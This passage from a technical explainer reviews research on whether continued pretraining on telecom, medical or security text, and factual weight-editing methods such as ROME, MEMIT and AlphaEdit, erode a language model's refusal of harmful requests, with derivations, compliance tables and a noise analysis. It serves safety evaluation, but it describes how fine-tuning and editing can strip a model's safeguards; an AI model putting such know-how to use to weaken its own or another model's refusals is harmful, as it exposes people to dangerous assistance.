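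Llama-3-8B, the base of the telecom model, is closer to Llama-3.1-8B than to Llama-2-7B. If it also refused about half of such requests, it had refusals that the telecom text could remove, and a control rate of 45% would put the text's share at 28 points. The instruction tuning could also have removed those refusals, since it taught the model to answer everything, and only a comparison with the control can separate the two effects. Refusals in base models also weaken the argument that a base model has none to lose, most of all for Qwen, so a study that starts from a Qwen base model should measure its refusals before adding any text.

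Still, the missing safety data is probably the larger cause. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that removing the safety datasets from the instruction mix changed the safety average but left most other skills about the same. Hsiung and colleagues took the two versions of Llama-2-7B described above and fine-tuned them further on Alpaca, a harmless dataset. The version with safety training got much worse, going from 3.3% to 32.3%. The version without it went from 63.3% to 55.3%, so further harmless training did not make it more compliant. Their experiment used question-answer data after instruction tuning, so it can't settle what training on raw text does before that stage. But the result is what we would expect if harmless training does most of its damage by removing deliberately taught refusals.

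### Medical models

The same test applies to medicine, where the published safety benchmarks measure something broader than refusal. Han, Kumar and colleagues introduced MedSafetyBench in 2024 to evaluate and improve the medical safety of language models. The *CARES* benchmark (2025) adds tests of how medical models handle adversarial prompts. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) presents a third benchmark, MedGuard, and reports that models had improved more in accuracy than in safety.

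That finding does not show that medical knowledge erodes safety, because safety can lag behind accuracy without any model losing a refusal if developers put more work into accuracy. As with the telecom results, interpreting a low safety score for a medical model requires knowing whether its developers started from a base or a chat model and what the later tuning contained. Safety scores for some medical models are not evidence about continued pretraining, because the models were specialised in another way. *TelecomGPT* (2024), in its overview of specialised models, lists Google's Med-PaLM 2 as the product of supervised fine-tuning on medical questions.

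Medical benchmarks also count failures that have little to do with refusal. PatientSafetyBench contains 466 short patient queries, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lists its five categories: dangerous advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed practice of medicine, health misinformation, and discrimination. A model that confidently misdiagnoses a rash may still refuse to help someone poison a relative. Researchers would need to separate these categories to attribute a rise in harm to lost refusal, and they would still need the control to attribute it to the medical text.

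### A security model that kept a low harm rate

Cybersecurity provides the best counterexample to the idea that continued pretraining on specialist text leaves a model compliant with harmful requests. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B into a chat model. Like the telecom models, it began as a base model (Llama-3.1-8B) and had continued pretraining on a large specialist corpus before it learned to follow instructions. Security text also seems more likely to weaken refusals than radio standards, since it often discusses attacks.

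The difference lies in the later training. The Cisco team used supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and added the results of several rounds of human testing to the preference data. *TelecomGPT* treats this kind of alignment as a standard third step after continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Maatouk and colleagues describe only the first two steps for their models.

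The finished security model handled 92% of 400 HarmBench prompts safely, more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. This is more surprising because Weerawardhena and colleagues report no dedicated safety alignment. Perhaps their general chat and preference data contained enough refusals to teach the model to refuse. This is plausible because in the Tulu2Mix experiment, the refusals already present in that general mix cut the HarmBench rate from 59.1% to 20.8%. The base model's refusals may also have helped.

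Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct has no matched control either, so training on security text might have lowered its refusal rate by a few points before later training restored it. Even without a control, we can conclude that a base model can be trained on a large amount of specialist text and still end up refusing most harmful requests. The developers' choices afterwards seem to matter more. DeepHat, another family of security models built on Llama and Qwen, is an extreme case. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe it as intentionally uncensored and optimised for offensive security work, so a high compliance rate would reflect what its developers wanted.

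Including safety data doesn't guarantee a safer model, though. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the researchers added several public safety datasets to the version of Tulu2Mix without refusals, and the HarmBench rate rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. They suspect the datasets were a poor fit because the "preferred" answers were only better than the alternatives, not necessarily good. When they instead used 200,000 examples from their own safety dataset, the rate fell to 3.1%. So even if a developer says a domain model received safety training, the finished model still needs to be tested for harmful compliance.

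## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a model's weights?

The developers of the telecom models updated every weight. With locate-and-edit methods, the developer instead writes down one fact, and an algorithm computes a change to one or a few weight matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which takes about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers built ROME to study how models store facts and did not intend it for large updates. Later that year, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the idea to thousands of facts.

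Both papers represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. An edit replaces $o$ with a new object $o^*$, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each triple covers only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The format also doesn't cover procedures or mathematics, so editing can't teach a model radio engineering, though it can correct a fact about a radio standard.

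### Causal tracing

The first step is to find where the model recalls the fact. Each layer's attention and feed-forward modules add their outputs to a running vector called the hidden state. Causal tracing tests which hidden states matter for recalling the fact by running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
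2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. The noise cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. To compare feed-forward and attention modules, they restored the outputs of each kind across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered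 only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name.

This pattern holds on average, but it has exceptions. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player".

### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing locates it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and applied ROME at nine layers. At layer 6, the default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding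 the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success, so a ceiling effect probably isn't the only explanation.

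The original results support tracing more strongly when averaged over many facts. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, and edits carried over best to new wordings when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Tracing may therefore help identify a sensible region to edit in a model as a whole without giving useful guidance about a particular fact. Later users often skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without running any traces.

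The dispute matters for refusal because "locating" a fact suggests that an edit will change only that fact. If an edit can override the same fact at almost any layer, the choice of layer gives little assurance that the edit won't affect the layer's other functions.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

The next step treats the feed-forward module as a kind of lookup table. The module turns a hidden state $h$ into an output $m$ in two stages:

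$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h)), \qquad m = Wk$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the hidden state, $W_{\text{in}}$ is the module's first weight matrix, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W$ is the second weight matrix. The vector $k$ is the key, and the output $m$ is the value that the layer returns for it. (Attention modules also have "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each stored key matches a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. In that account each unit of the layer is a separate memory, whereas ROME treats the whole matrix $W$ as one memory. If the columns of $K$ are all the keys the layer has learned and the columns of $V$ are their values, then $WK \approx V$. The derivation assumes that pretraining left $W$ at the best possible fit to those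 pairs, which is convenient but can't be checked directly.

The same $W$ processes every token of every prompt. A harmful request also produces keys at this layer, so changing $W$ can alter the layer's output for those keys.

### Choosing the key and the value

To get the key for the Eiffel Tower, ROME runs short texts ending in the tower's name through the model and records $k$ at the last token of the name. It averages $k$ over texts with different random openings, because the key varies with the words before the name. Without these openings, the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

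ROME then looks for a value that will make the model answer "Rome". It replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector $z$ and improves $z$ by gradient descent, leaving all the weights alone for now. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ in place, $p$ is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the $x_j$ are $N$ random openings. The first part makes "Rome" likely. The second penalises any change in how the model continues $p'$, the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

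The second part is necessary because the key carries almost no information about the relation. The model processes each token using only that token and the text before it, and "is located in" comes after the name. Questions about the tower's height or architect can therefore produce nearly the same key, and the new value has to work for all of them, but sometimes it doesn't. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, it generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

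### ROME's weight change

ROME then computes a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v$, the best $z$ it found, for the key $k$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. This $W'$ minimises $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k = v$.

Write $C = KK^\top$. Because $W$ was already the best fit to the old pairs, $WC = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $L$, a vector, gives $W'C = VK^\top + Lk^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = Lk^\top$, and so

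$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The numerator of $L$ is the difference between the target value $v$ and the value the layer currently returns for $k$. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that $W'k$ equals $v$ exactly. The change has rank one, which gives the method its name. For any input key, the edit can therefore move the layer's output only along the direction $L$.

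$C$ records how strongly the old keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of every key a model learned in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors that GPT-2 XL or GPT-J produces on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. These vectors come from every token in the articles, not only the names of subjects. The sample size doesn't by itself affect ROME's formula, because multiplying $C$ by a constant cancels out and only the relative frequency of the directions matters.

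### An illustration with two directions

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not a measurement from any model. Suppose that keys and values have only two entries each, and that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The reference text uses the first direction four times as heavily as the second. The layer now returns $Wk = (1, 1)$, so the gap is $(1, 0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. That makes $L = (0.8, 0)$, and the change to the weights is

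$$L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit works, since $W'k = (2, 1)$. The output shifts by 0.2 for the common key $(1, 0)$ and by 0.8 for the rare key $(0, 1)$. Splitting the change evenly would also store the fact, shifting each output by 0.5, but the total squared error, weighted by $C$, would be $4 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$, compared with $4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$ for ROME's solution. The formula reduces the total error by putting more of the change on keys that are rare in the reference text.

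So the method protects directions that are common in the reference text, where harmful requests may be rare. Wikipedia has articles on poisons and explosives, but few of its sentences are requests for help using them. If the keys that lead to a refusal depend on directions that are rare in Wikipedia, $C$ gives those keys little protection.

Two other conditions have to hold before a refusal is at risk. One is that the edited key must overlap with those directions. For any other key $q$, the shift is

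$$(W' - W)\,q = L\,(k^\top C^{-1} q)$$

which is zero if the weighted overlap in the brackets is zero. If the edited key had been $(1, 0)$ and the new value $(2, 0)$, for instance, the rare key $(0, 1)$ would not have moved at all. The other condition is that the shift must be large enough, and in the right direction, to change what the model writes.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured both the shifts and the answers in small GPT-2-style models that they had trained on invented facts. In a 6-layer model, the average shift was 19.2 for other facts about the edited subject and 3.8 for facts that shared only the relation. In a 24-layer model trained on a more realistic network of facts, the averages were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7. Yet that model kept its original answer for 99.8% of the facts with the same relation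 and only 16.5% of those with the same subject. A layer's output can evidently shift a fair amount without changing the answer, so a shift in the keys of a harmful request would not prove that the model would no longer refuse it.

### How MEMIT stores thousands of facts

Applying ROME repeatedly soon causes trouble. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that it did well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. MEMIT solves for a whole batch of facts at once. If $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts and $M_1$ their desired values, the change to one layer is

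$$\Delta = RK_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

$R$ holds the gaps between the desired and current values, and $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from a sample of text. $C_0$ therefore has the same role as ROME's $C$, except that its scale also affects the update. The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the old keys relative to the new facts.

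According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the methods is that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the error. In the two-direction illustration with $C_0 = C$, MEMIT's change has a top row of 0.11 and 0.44. It moves the output only 56% of the way to the target, but still shifts the output for the rare key four times as much as for the common one. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink both shifts and store the fact less firmly. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) sets $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model, both with 100,000 samples of Wikipedia-based text.

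MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds a hidden state $z$ at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and $z$, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest, so each layer contributes about a sixth of the total. MEMIT runs the prompts again after each step because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it.

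Spreading the change across six matrices instead of one keeps each matrix closer to its original. Meng and colleagues chose this approach because earlier work had linked small changes to robustness. We can't tell from the formula alone whether refusals survive six small changes better than one large one.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that MEMIT's trade-off between old and new facts lets damage build up over many batches. Their method confines the change to directions that the old keys hardly use. They take keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and split $K_0K_0^\top$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the keys use it. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and put the rest in a matrix $\hat U$. The projector is then

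$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

The remaining directions form the null space of the preserved keys. A change confined to them leaves the layer's output for those keys the same. The result would be exact if the eigenvalues were exactly zero, but in practice they rarely are. Let $K_p$ hold the keys from earlier batches of edits. The two formulas for sequential editing then look very similar:

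$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^\top(K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top + K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

In AlphaEdit, the projector $P$ replaces the term that protects $K_0$, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

AlphaEdit could not edit the two-direction model at all, because the reference text uses both directions. Suppose we add a third direction that the text never uses, so that $C = \text{diag}(4, 1, 0)$, and set $k = (1, 1, 1)$ and $v = (2, 1, 1)$. AlphaEdit's formula then changes a single weight, by 0.5. The outputs for the common key and the rare key stay the same, while the output for the key $(0, 0, 1)$ changes by the full 0.5. So AlphaEdit would protect harmful requests that are merely rare in the reference text, and ROME would not. But if the keys of harmful requests depend on directions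 that the text never uses, AlphaEdit pushes the edits towards those directions. This is an inference from the formula, and the numbers are again invented. SAME, an editor by Wang and colleagues, adds harmful questions to the preserved material.

### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Researchers evaluate these edits with three standard scores, usually on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled. One of them places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara.

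Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the edited prompt ("The headquarters of Gazi University is in"). Generalisation makes the same comparison on rewordings of the prompt, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Specificity tests similar subjects that the edit should not affect. Turkey's Agricultural Bank also has its headquarters in Ankara, so after an edit that changes the university's location from Ankara to Glasgow, the model passes if it still gives Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow for the bank.

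| Model | Edits | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

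The GPT-J figures come from Meng and colleagues and the Llama figures from Fang and colleagues. ROME's scores near 50% are about what choosing randomly between the two objects would give. Even AlphaEdit lost more than 21 points of specificity, so its guarantee for preserved keys did not cover many close neighbours of the edited facts. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT also depends on the setup. When Wang and colleagues made 1,000 harmless edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods had an efficacy above 99%, but MEMIT's specificity was 82.0% and AlphaEdit's was 65.2%.

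Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores as Fang and colleagues after 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 edits efficacy on Llama-3-8B fell to 49.0%. Efficacy on GPT-J fell to 48.3% and then rose back to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, which may be an artefact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-3.8B, where efficacy stayed below 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's extra rescaling step after the feed-forward module breaks the assumption that a change in the weights passes directly to the hidden state.

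They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text while their efficacy was still about 99%. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. Comparing the probabilities of two objects can't detect this damage, so many papers add a fluency score and a consistency score. The fluency score falls when the text becomes repetitive, and the consistency score compares the model's text about the subject with reference articles.

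None of these scores measures refusal. The prompts are about headquarters, birthplaces and sports, so a model could score 100% on efficacy, generalisation and specificity and still comply with every harmful request. Fluent answers to those requests wouldn't lower its fluency score. The original experiments could hardly have revealed the problem, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are base models. AlphaEdit's evaluation included a newer Llama model, but Suresh and Hariharan point out that the evaluation didn't test safety, so they added XSTest to their own.

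## How many factual edits does it take to weaken refusal?

Few papers on model editing test the edited model on harmful requests. The most direct measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and NSE (neuron-level sequential editing, another locate-and-edit method) to write harmless CounterFact statements into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They reported how often the models complied with harmful requests after every 500 edits.

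| Edits | Llama, MEMIT | Llama, NSE | Llama, AlphaEdit | Qwen, MEMIT | Qwen, NSE | Qwen, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 500 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 8.7% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| 1,500 | 12.7% | 13.1% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 14.0% |
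| 2,500 | 14.9% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 9.9% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| 3,000 | – | – | – | 9.7% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| 3,500 | – | – | – | 10.7% | 17.4% | Collapsed |

No single threshold holds across editing methods and models. AlphaEdit's rate on Llama had begun to rise by 1,500 edits and peaked at 2,000, while NSE's barely changed until 2,500. MEMIT's rate on Qwen was within about a point of the unedited model's after 3,500 edits.

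Wang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions and answers. On Llama, the compliance rates were 14.1% for MEMIT, 14.4% for NSE and 13.0% for AlphaEdit. On Qwen, they were 9.3%, 10.4% and 12.1%. The editors' ranking isn't stable at this number of edits. On Llama, AlphaEdit had the highest rate of the three after the CounterFact edits and the lowest after the ZsRE edits. The harm scores from GPT-5 hardly changed either. Llama's average was 1.68 before editing and between 1.65 and 1.70 after 1,000 edits from either dataset.

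The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had compliance rates of 12.7%, 13.0% and 11.7% after 1,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, NSE and AlphaEdit, respectively. The paper gives no unedited rate for this model, so we can't calculate a change. But NSE's efficacy was only 41.5%, compared with 100% for the other two editors. If storing the facts weakened refusal much, NSE should have had a clearly lower compliance rate than the others, but its rate was about the same.

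### How much of the rise is noise?

Wang and colleagues give one rate per setting, with no error bars, so we have to estimate the noise ourselves. For that we need the number of test prompts, which is very probably 700, judging from the reported percentages. In another of the paper's tables, rates such as 26.71%, 33.29% and 56.71% correspond to 187, 233 and 397 answers out of 700. Every rate in the table above also matches a whole number of answers out of 700, although about three in ten percentages with one decimal place would not.

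With $n$ prompts and a true compliance rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.123 \times 0.877}{700}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percentage points for the unedited Llama. The edited model's rate has its own error, so the standard error of the difference between the two is larger, at about 1.8 points. A common rule of thumb ignores differences smaller than two standard errors.

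| Model and editor | Edits | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MEMIT | 2,500 | 86 | 104 | 1.4 |
| Llama, NSE | 2,500 | 86 | 115 | 2.2 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 86 | 117 | 2.4 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 86 | 147 | 4.4 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 2,500 | 86 | 125 | 2.9 |
| Qwen, MEMIT | 3,500 | 68 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Qwen, NSE | 3,500 | 68 | 122 | 4.2 |
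| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 3,000 | 68 | 109 | 3.3 |

AlphaEdit's peak on Llama and NSE's last result on Qwen are far too large to be sampling noise. The differences of 2.2 and 2.4 standard errors are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment produced more than 30 rates, and one or two would probably differ by more than two standard errors by chance even if editing did nothing. AlphaEdit's 1,500-edit result has some additional support because it is part of a steady climb from 12.3% to 21.0%. After 1,000 edits, no editor had changed either model's rate by more than about 1.5 standard errors on either dataset.

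MEMIT's rise on Llama is hard to tell from noise, but the calculation above may be too strict. It is meant for separate samples, and Wang and colleagues probably used the same prompts before and after editing. If so, the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed category. The 18 extra harmful answers would be strong evidence of a real effect if 18 prompts went from safe to harmful and none went the other way, but weak evidence if 68 became harmful and 50 became safe. The rise would reach two standard errors if no more than about 80 of the 700 answers changed category, which can only be checked with the individual answers.

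There is also some variation that more prompts wouldn't remove, because a different selection or order of facts produces a different edited model. The paper contains one accidental glimpse of this. It lists the compliance rate for NSE on Qwen after 1,000 CounterFact edits twice, as 7.4% in one table and 9.1% in another. If these come from two runs, the result moved by 12 prompts without any change in the method. (One of them could also be a typing error.)

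### Lost refusal or a broken model?

Compliance did rise under AlphaEdit, but it is less clear that the model lost only its refusals. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, the edited Llama scored 0.57 on MMLU with each of the three editors. Wang and colleagues give no MMLU scores for 2,000 or 2,500 edits, where the rise in compliance appears.

AlphaEdit had the clearest rise in compliance, but its editing scores suggest that something else was going wrong by then. Between 1,000 and 2,000 edits, its generalisation on Llama fell from 94.9% to 86.9%, so the model applied a smaller share of the new facts to reworded prompts. MEMIT and NSE stayed at about 93%.

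After the peak, AlphaEdit's compliance rate fell from 21.0% to 17.9%. The difference is only 22 answers out of 700, or about 1.5 standard errors, so it isn't evidence that refusal came back. Wang and colleagues suggest that a decline in the model's general ability may explain the fall, but noise seems a simpler explanation. Efficacy stayed at 99.0% between the two points, and generalisation and specificity both improved slightly.

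Qwen is a clearer case of general damage. After 1,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, its MMLU score was 0.47, compared with 0.64 under MEMIT and 0.61 under NSE. It also did much worse than the MEMIT version at judging whether sentences are grammatical (0.49 against 0.78) and whether one sentence follows from another (0.43 against 0.66). Its harmful-compliance rate was 9.6%, almost exactly the unedited rate, so the model had lost a good deal of general ability before its compliance changed measurably. The later rate of 15.6%, at 3,000 edits, was measured no more than 500 edits before the model collapsed.

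NSE's rise in compliance on Qwen has a milder form of the same problem, because its efficacy fell from 99.2% to 87.8% over the series. MEMIT's efficacy was still 97.4% at 3,500 edits, and its compliance rate stayed flat. This suggests that refusals weaken as part of wider damage to the model and not as a separate effect of adding facts. NSE on Llama fits less well, since its efficacy and generalisation held steady while compliance reached 16.4%, but that is one of the statistically weaker results.

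If the Llama model with 2,000 AlphaEdit edits scored normally on MMLU and wrote coherent but harmful replies, we could say with some confidence that it had lost its refusal behavior.

### Earlier results with dozens of edits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a more alarming conclusion in an earlier paper, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, reporting that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. They inserted CounterFact statements into base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly one fact at a time, and measured safety with TruthfulQA and ToxiGen.

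Neither test measures refusal. Both were multiple choice, and in ToxiGen the model judged whether a statement was hateful rather than continuing it. Some of the scores for Llama-2-7B-chat are below, where higher is better.

| Editor | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.2% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| ROME | 20 | 29.1% | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| ROME | 50 | 25.0% | 49.6% | 27.0% |
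| ROME | 100 | 29.7% | 51.4% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 20 | 30.0% | 50.2% | 47.0% |
| MEMIT | 50 | 28.2% | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 24.7% | 49.0% | 44.9% |

After 20 ROME edits, the two safety scores had dropped by 1 and 3 points, which is within the noise for benchmarks of this size (TruthfulQA has 817 questions and this version of ToxiGen has 940 statements). Truthfulness fell further at 50 edits, but by then MMLU had dropped to 27.0%, about what guessing would give. At 100 edits, the model had stopped producing usable answers and got almost no MMLU questions right, yet both safety scores were nearly back to where they started.

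Li and colleagues noticed this recovery and attributed it to the breakdown of the model's knowledge. The ToxiGen results show how such a breakdown can raise a score. Several of the broken models in the paper scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%, which add up to 100%. We would expect this if each broken model gave every statement the same label, so that its score depended only on which label it chose. The higher of these scores is above the unedited chat model's 51.8%.

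The chat model's MMLU scores under ROME also need some caution, because they nearly match the base model's. The paper lists 27.00% for the chat model and 27.01% for the base model after 50 edits, and 0.07% for both after 100. On school mathematics, the unedited chat model scored 20.3% and the unedited base model 14.4%, but both scored 15.31% after one edit. The researchers may have entered one model's results twice. The conclusion that ROME breaks models within about 100 separate edits doesn't depend on the doubtful rows, because Mistral-7B-Instruct's MMLU score also fell under ROME, from 53.5% to 41.2% after 50 edits and 18.8% after 100. Wang and colleagues also saw Llama-3-8B-Instruct collapse under ROME in a run of 100 edits with harmful content.

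The result for 100 MEMIT edits is the paper's best evidence that editing can make a model less safe without making it collapse. Truthfulness fell by 5.5 points, about 2.5 standard errors, while the MMLU score did not change. But the edits wrote 100 false statements into the model, which might make it less truthful without making it more willing to help with a crime.

Li and colleagues also applied 10,000 edits to each of several models, after which the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. They call this the muting effect, and a muted model would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero.

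### Why the counts differ between papers

Li and colleagues found that MEMIT destroyed the base version of Llama-2-7B within 500 edits. Wang and colleagues found that it still had an efficacy of 99.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,500. The models differ, but the number of separate weight updates probably matters too. Writing 500 facts one at a time changes the weights 500 times. Suresh and Hariharan wrote 2,000 facts in batches of 100, which takes only 20 updates, each computed for 100 facts together.

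Papers also define a successful edit differently. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a new editor, reports that ROME and MEMIT lose almost all their efficacy on CounterFact after a long stream of edits, on both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It counts an edit as successful only if the model's answer exactly matches the new fact, a much stricter test than the comparison of two probabilities that Wang and colleagues use.

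A number of edits that was safe in one paper therefore can't serve as a limit for another editor, model or batch size. A developer would have to measure refusal on the edited model.

### Can one edit weaken refusal?

In one experiment in *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found higher compliance after a single edit. They used ROME to write one question and its answer into Llama-2-7b-chat. The questions came from NoIntentEdit, a set of about 40 that they describe as harmless but that touch on topics such as hate speech, cruelty, racism and advanced technology. They made a separate edited model for each test set and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

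| Test set | Unedited | After one edit |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.81% | 25.19% |
| DangerousQA | 8.50% | 13.50% |
| HarmfulQA | 23.99% | 25.18% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55% | 38.43% |
| HEx-PHI | 42.42% | 43.64% |

Compliance rose on all five sets, but some of the increases were small. The model gave four more harmful answers on the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. It gave ten more on the 200 requests in DangerousQA, an increase of about 1.6 standard errors. The increase on AdvBench was slightly above two standard errors.

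The choice of edits limits what we can learn about ordinary updates. Hazra and colleagues chose them to highlight edits that could compromise safety, so the set may be close to the worst case for harmless edits. Correcting the location of a university's headquarters is a much more ordinary edit, and the Llama results from Wang and colleagues suggest that 500 such edits have no measurable effect.

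The unedited model's scores are also surprisingly high. Hazra and colleagues report a harm rate of 42.42% on HEx-PHI, while Qi, Panda and colleagues measured 0% for Llama-2-7B's official chat model on the same benchmark, also with GPT-4 as the judge. Hazra and colleagues may have used a prompt template that weakened the chat model's refusals before any editing, or counted milder answers as harmful. Editing may weaken refusals more easily in a model that already complies with four in ten requests than in one that refuses nearly all of them.

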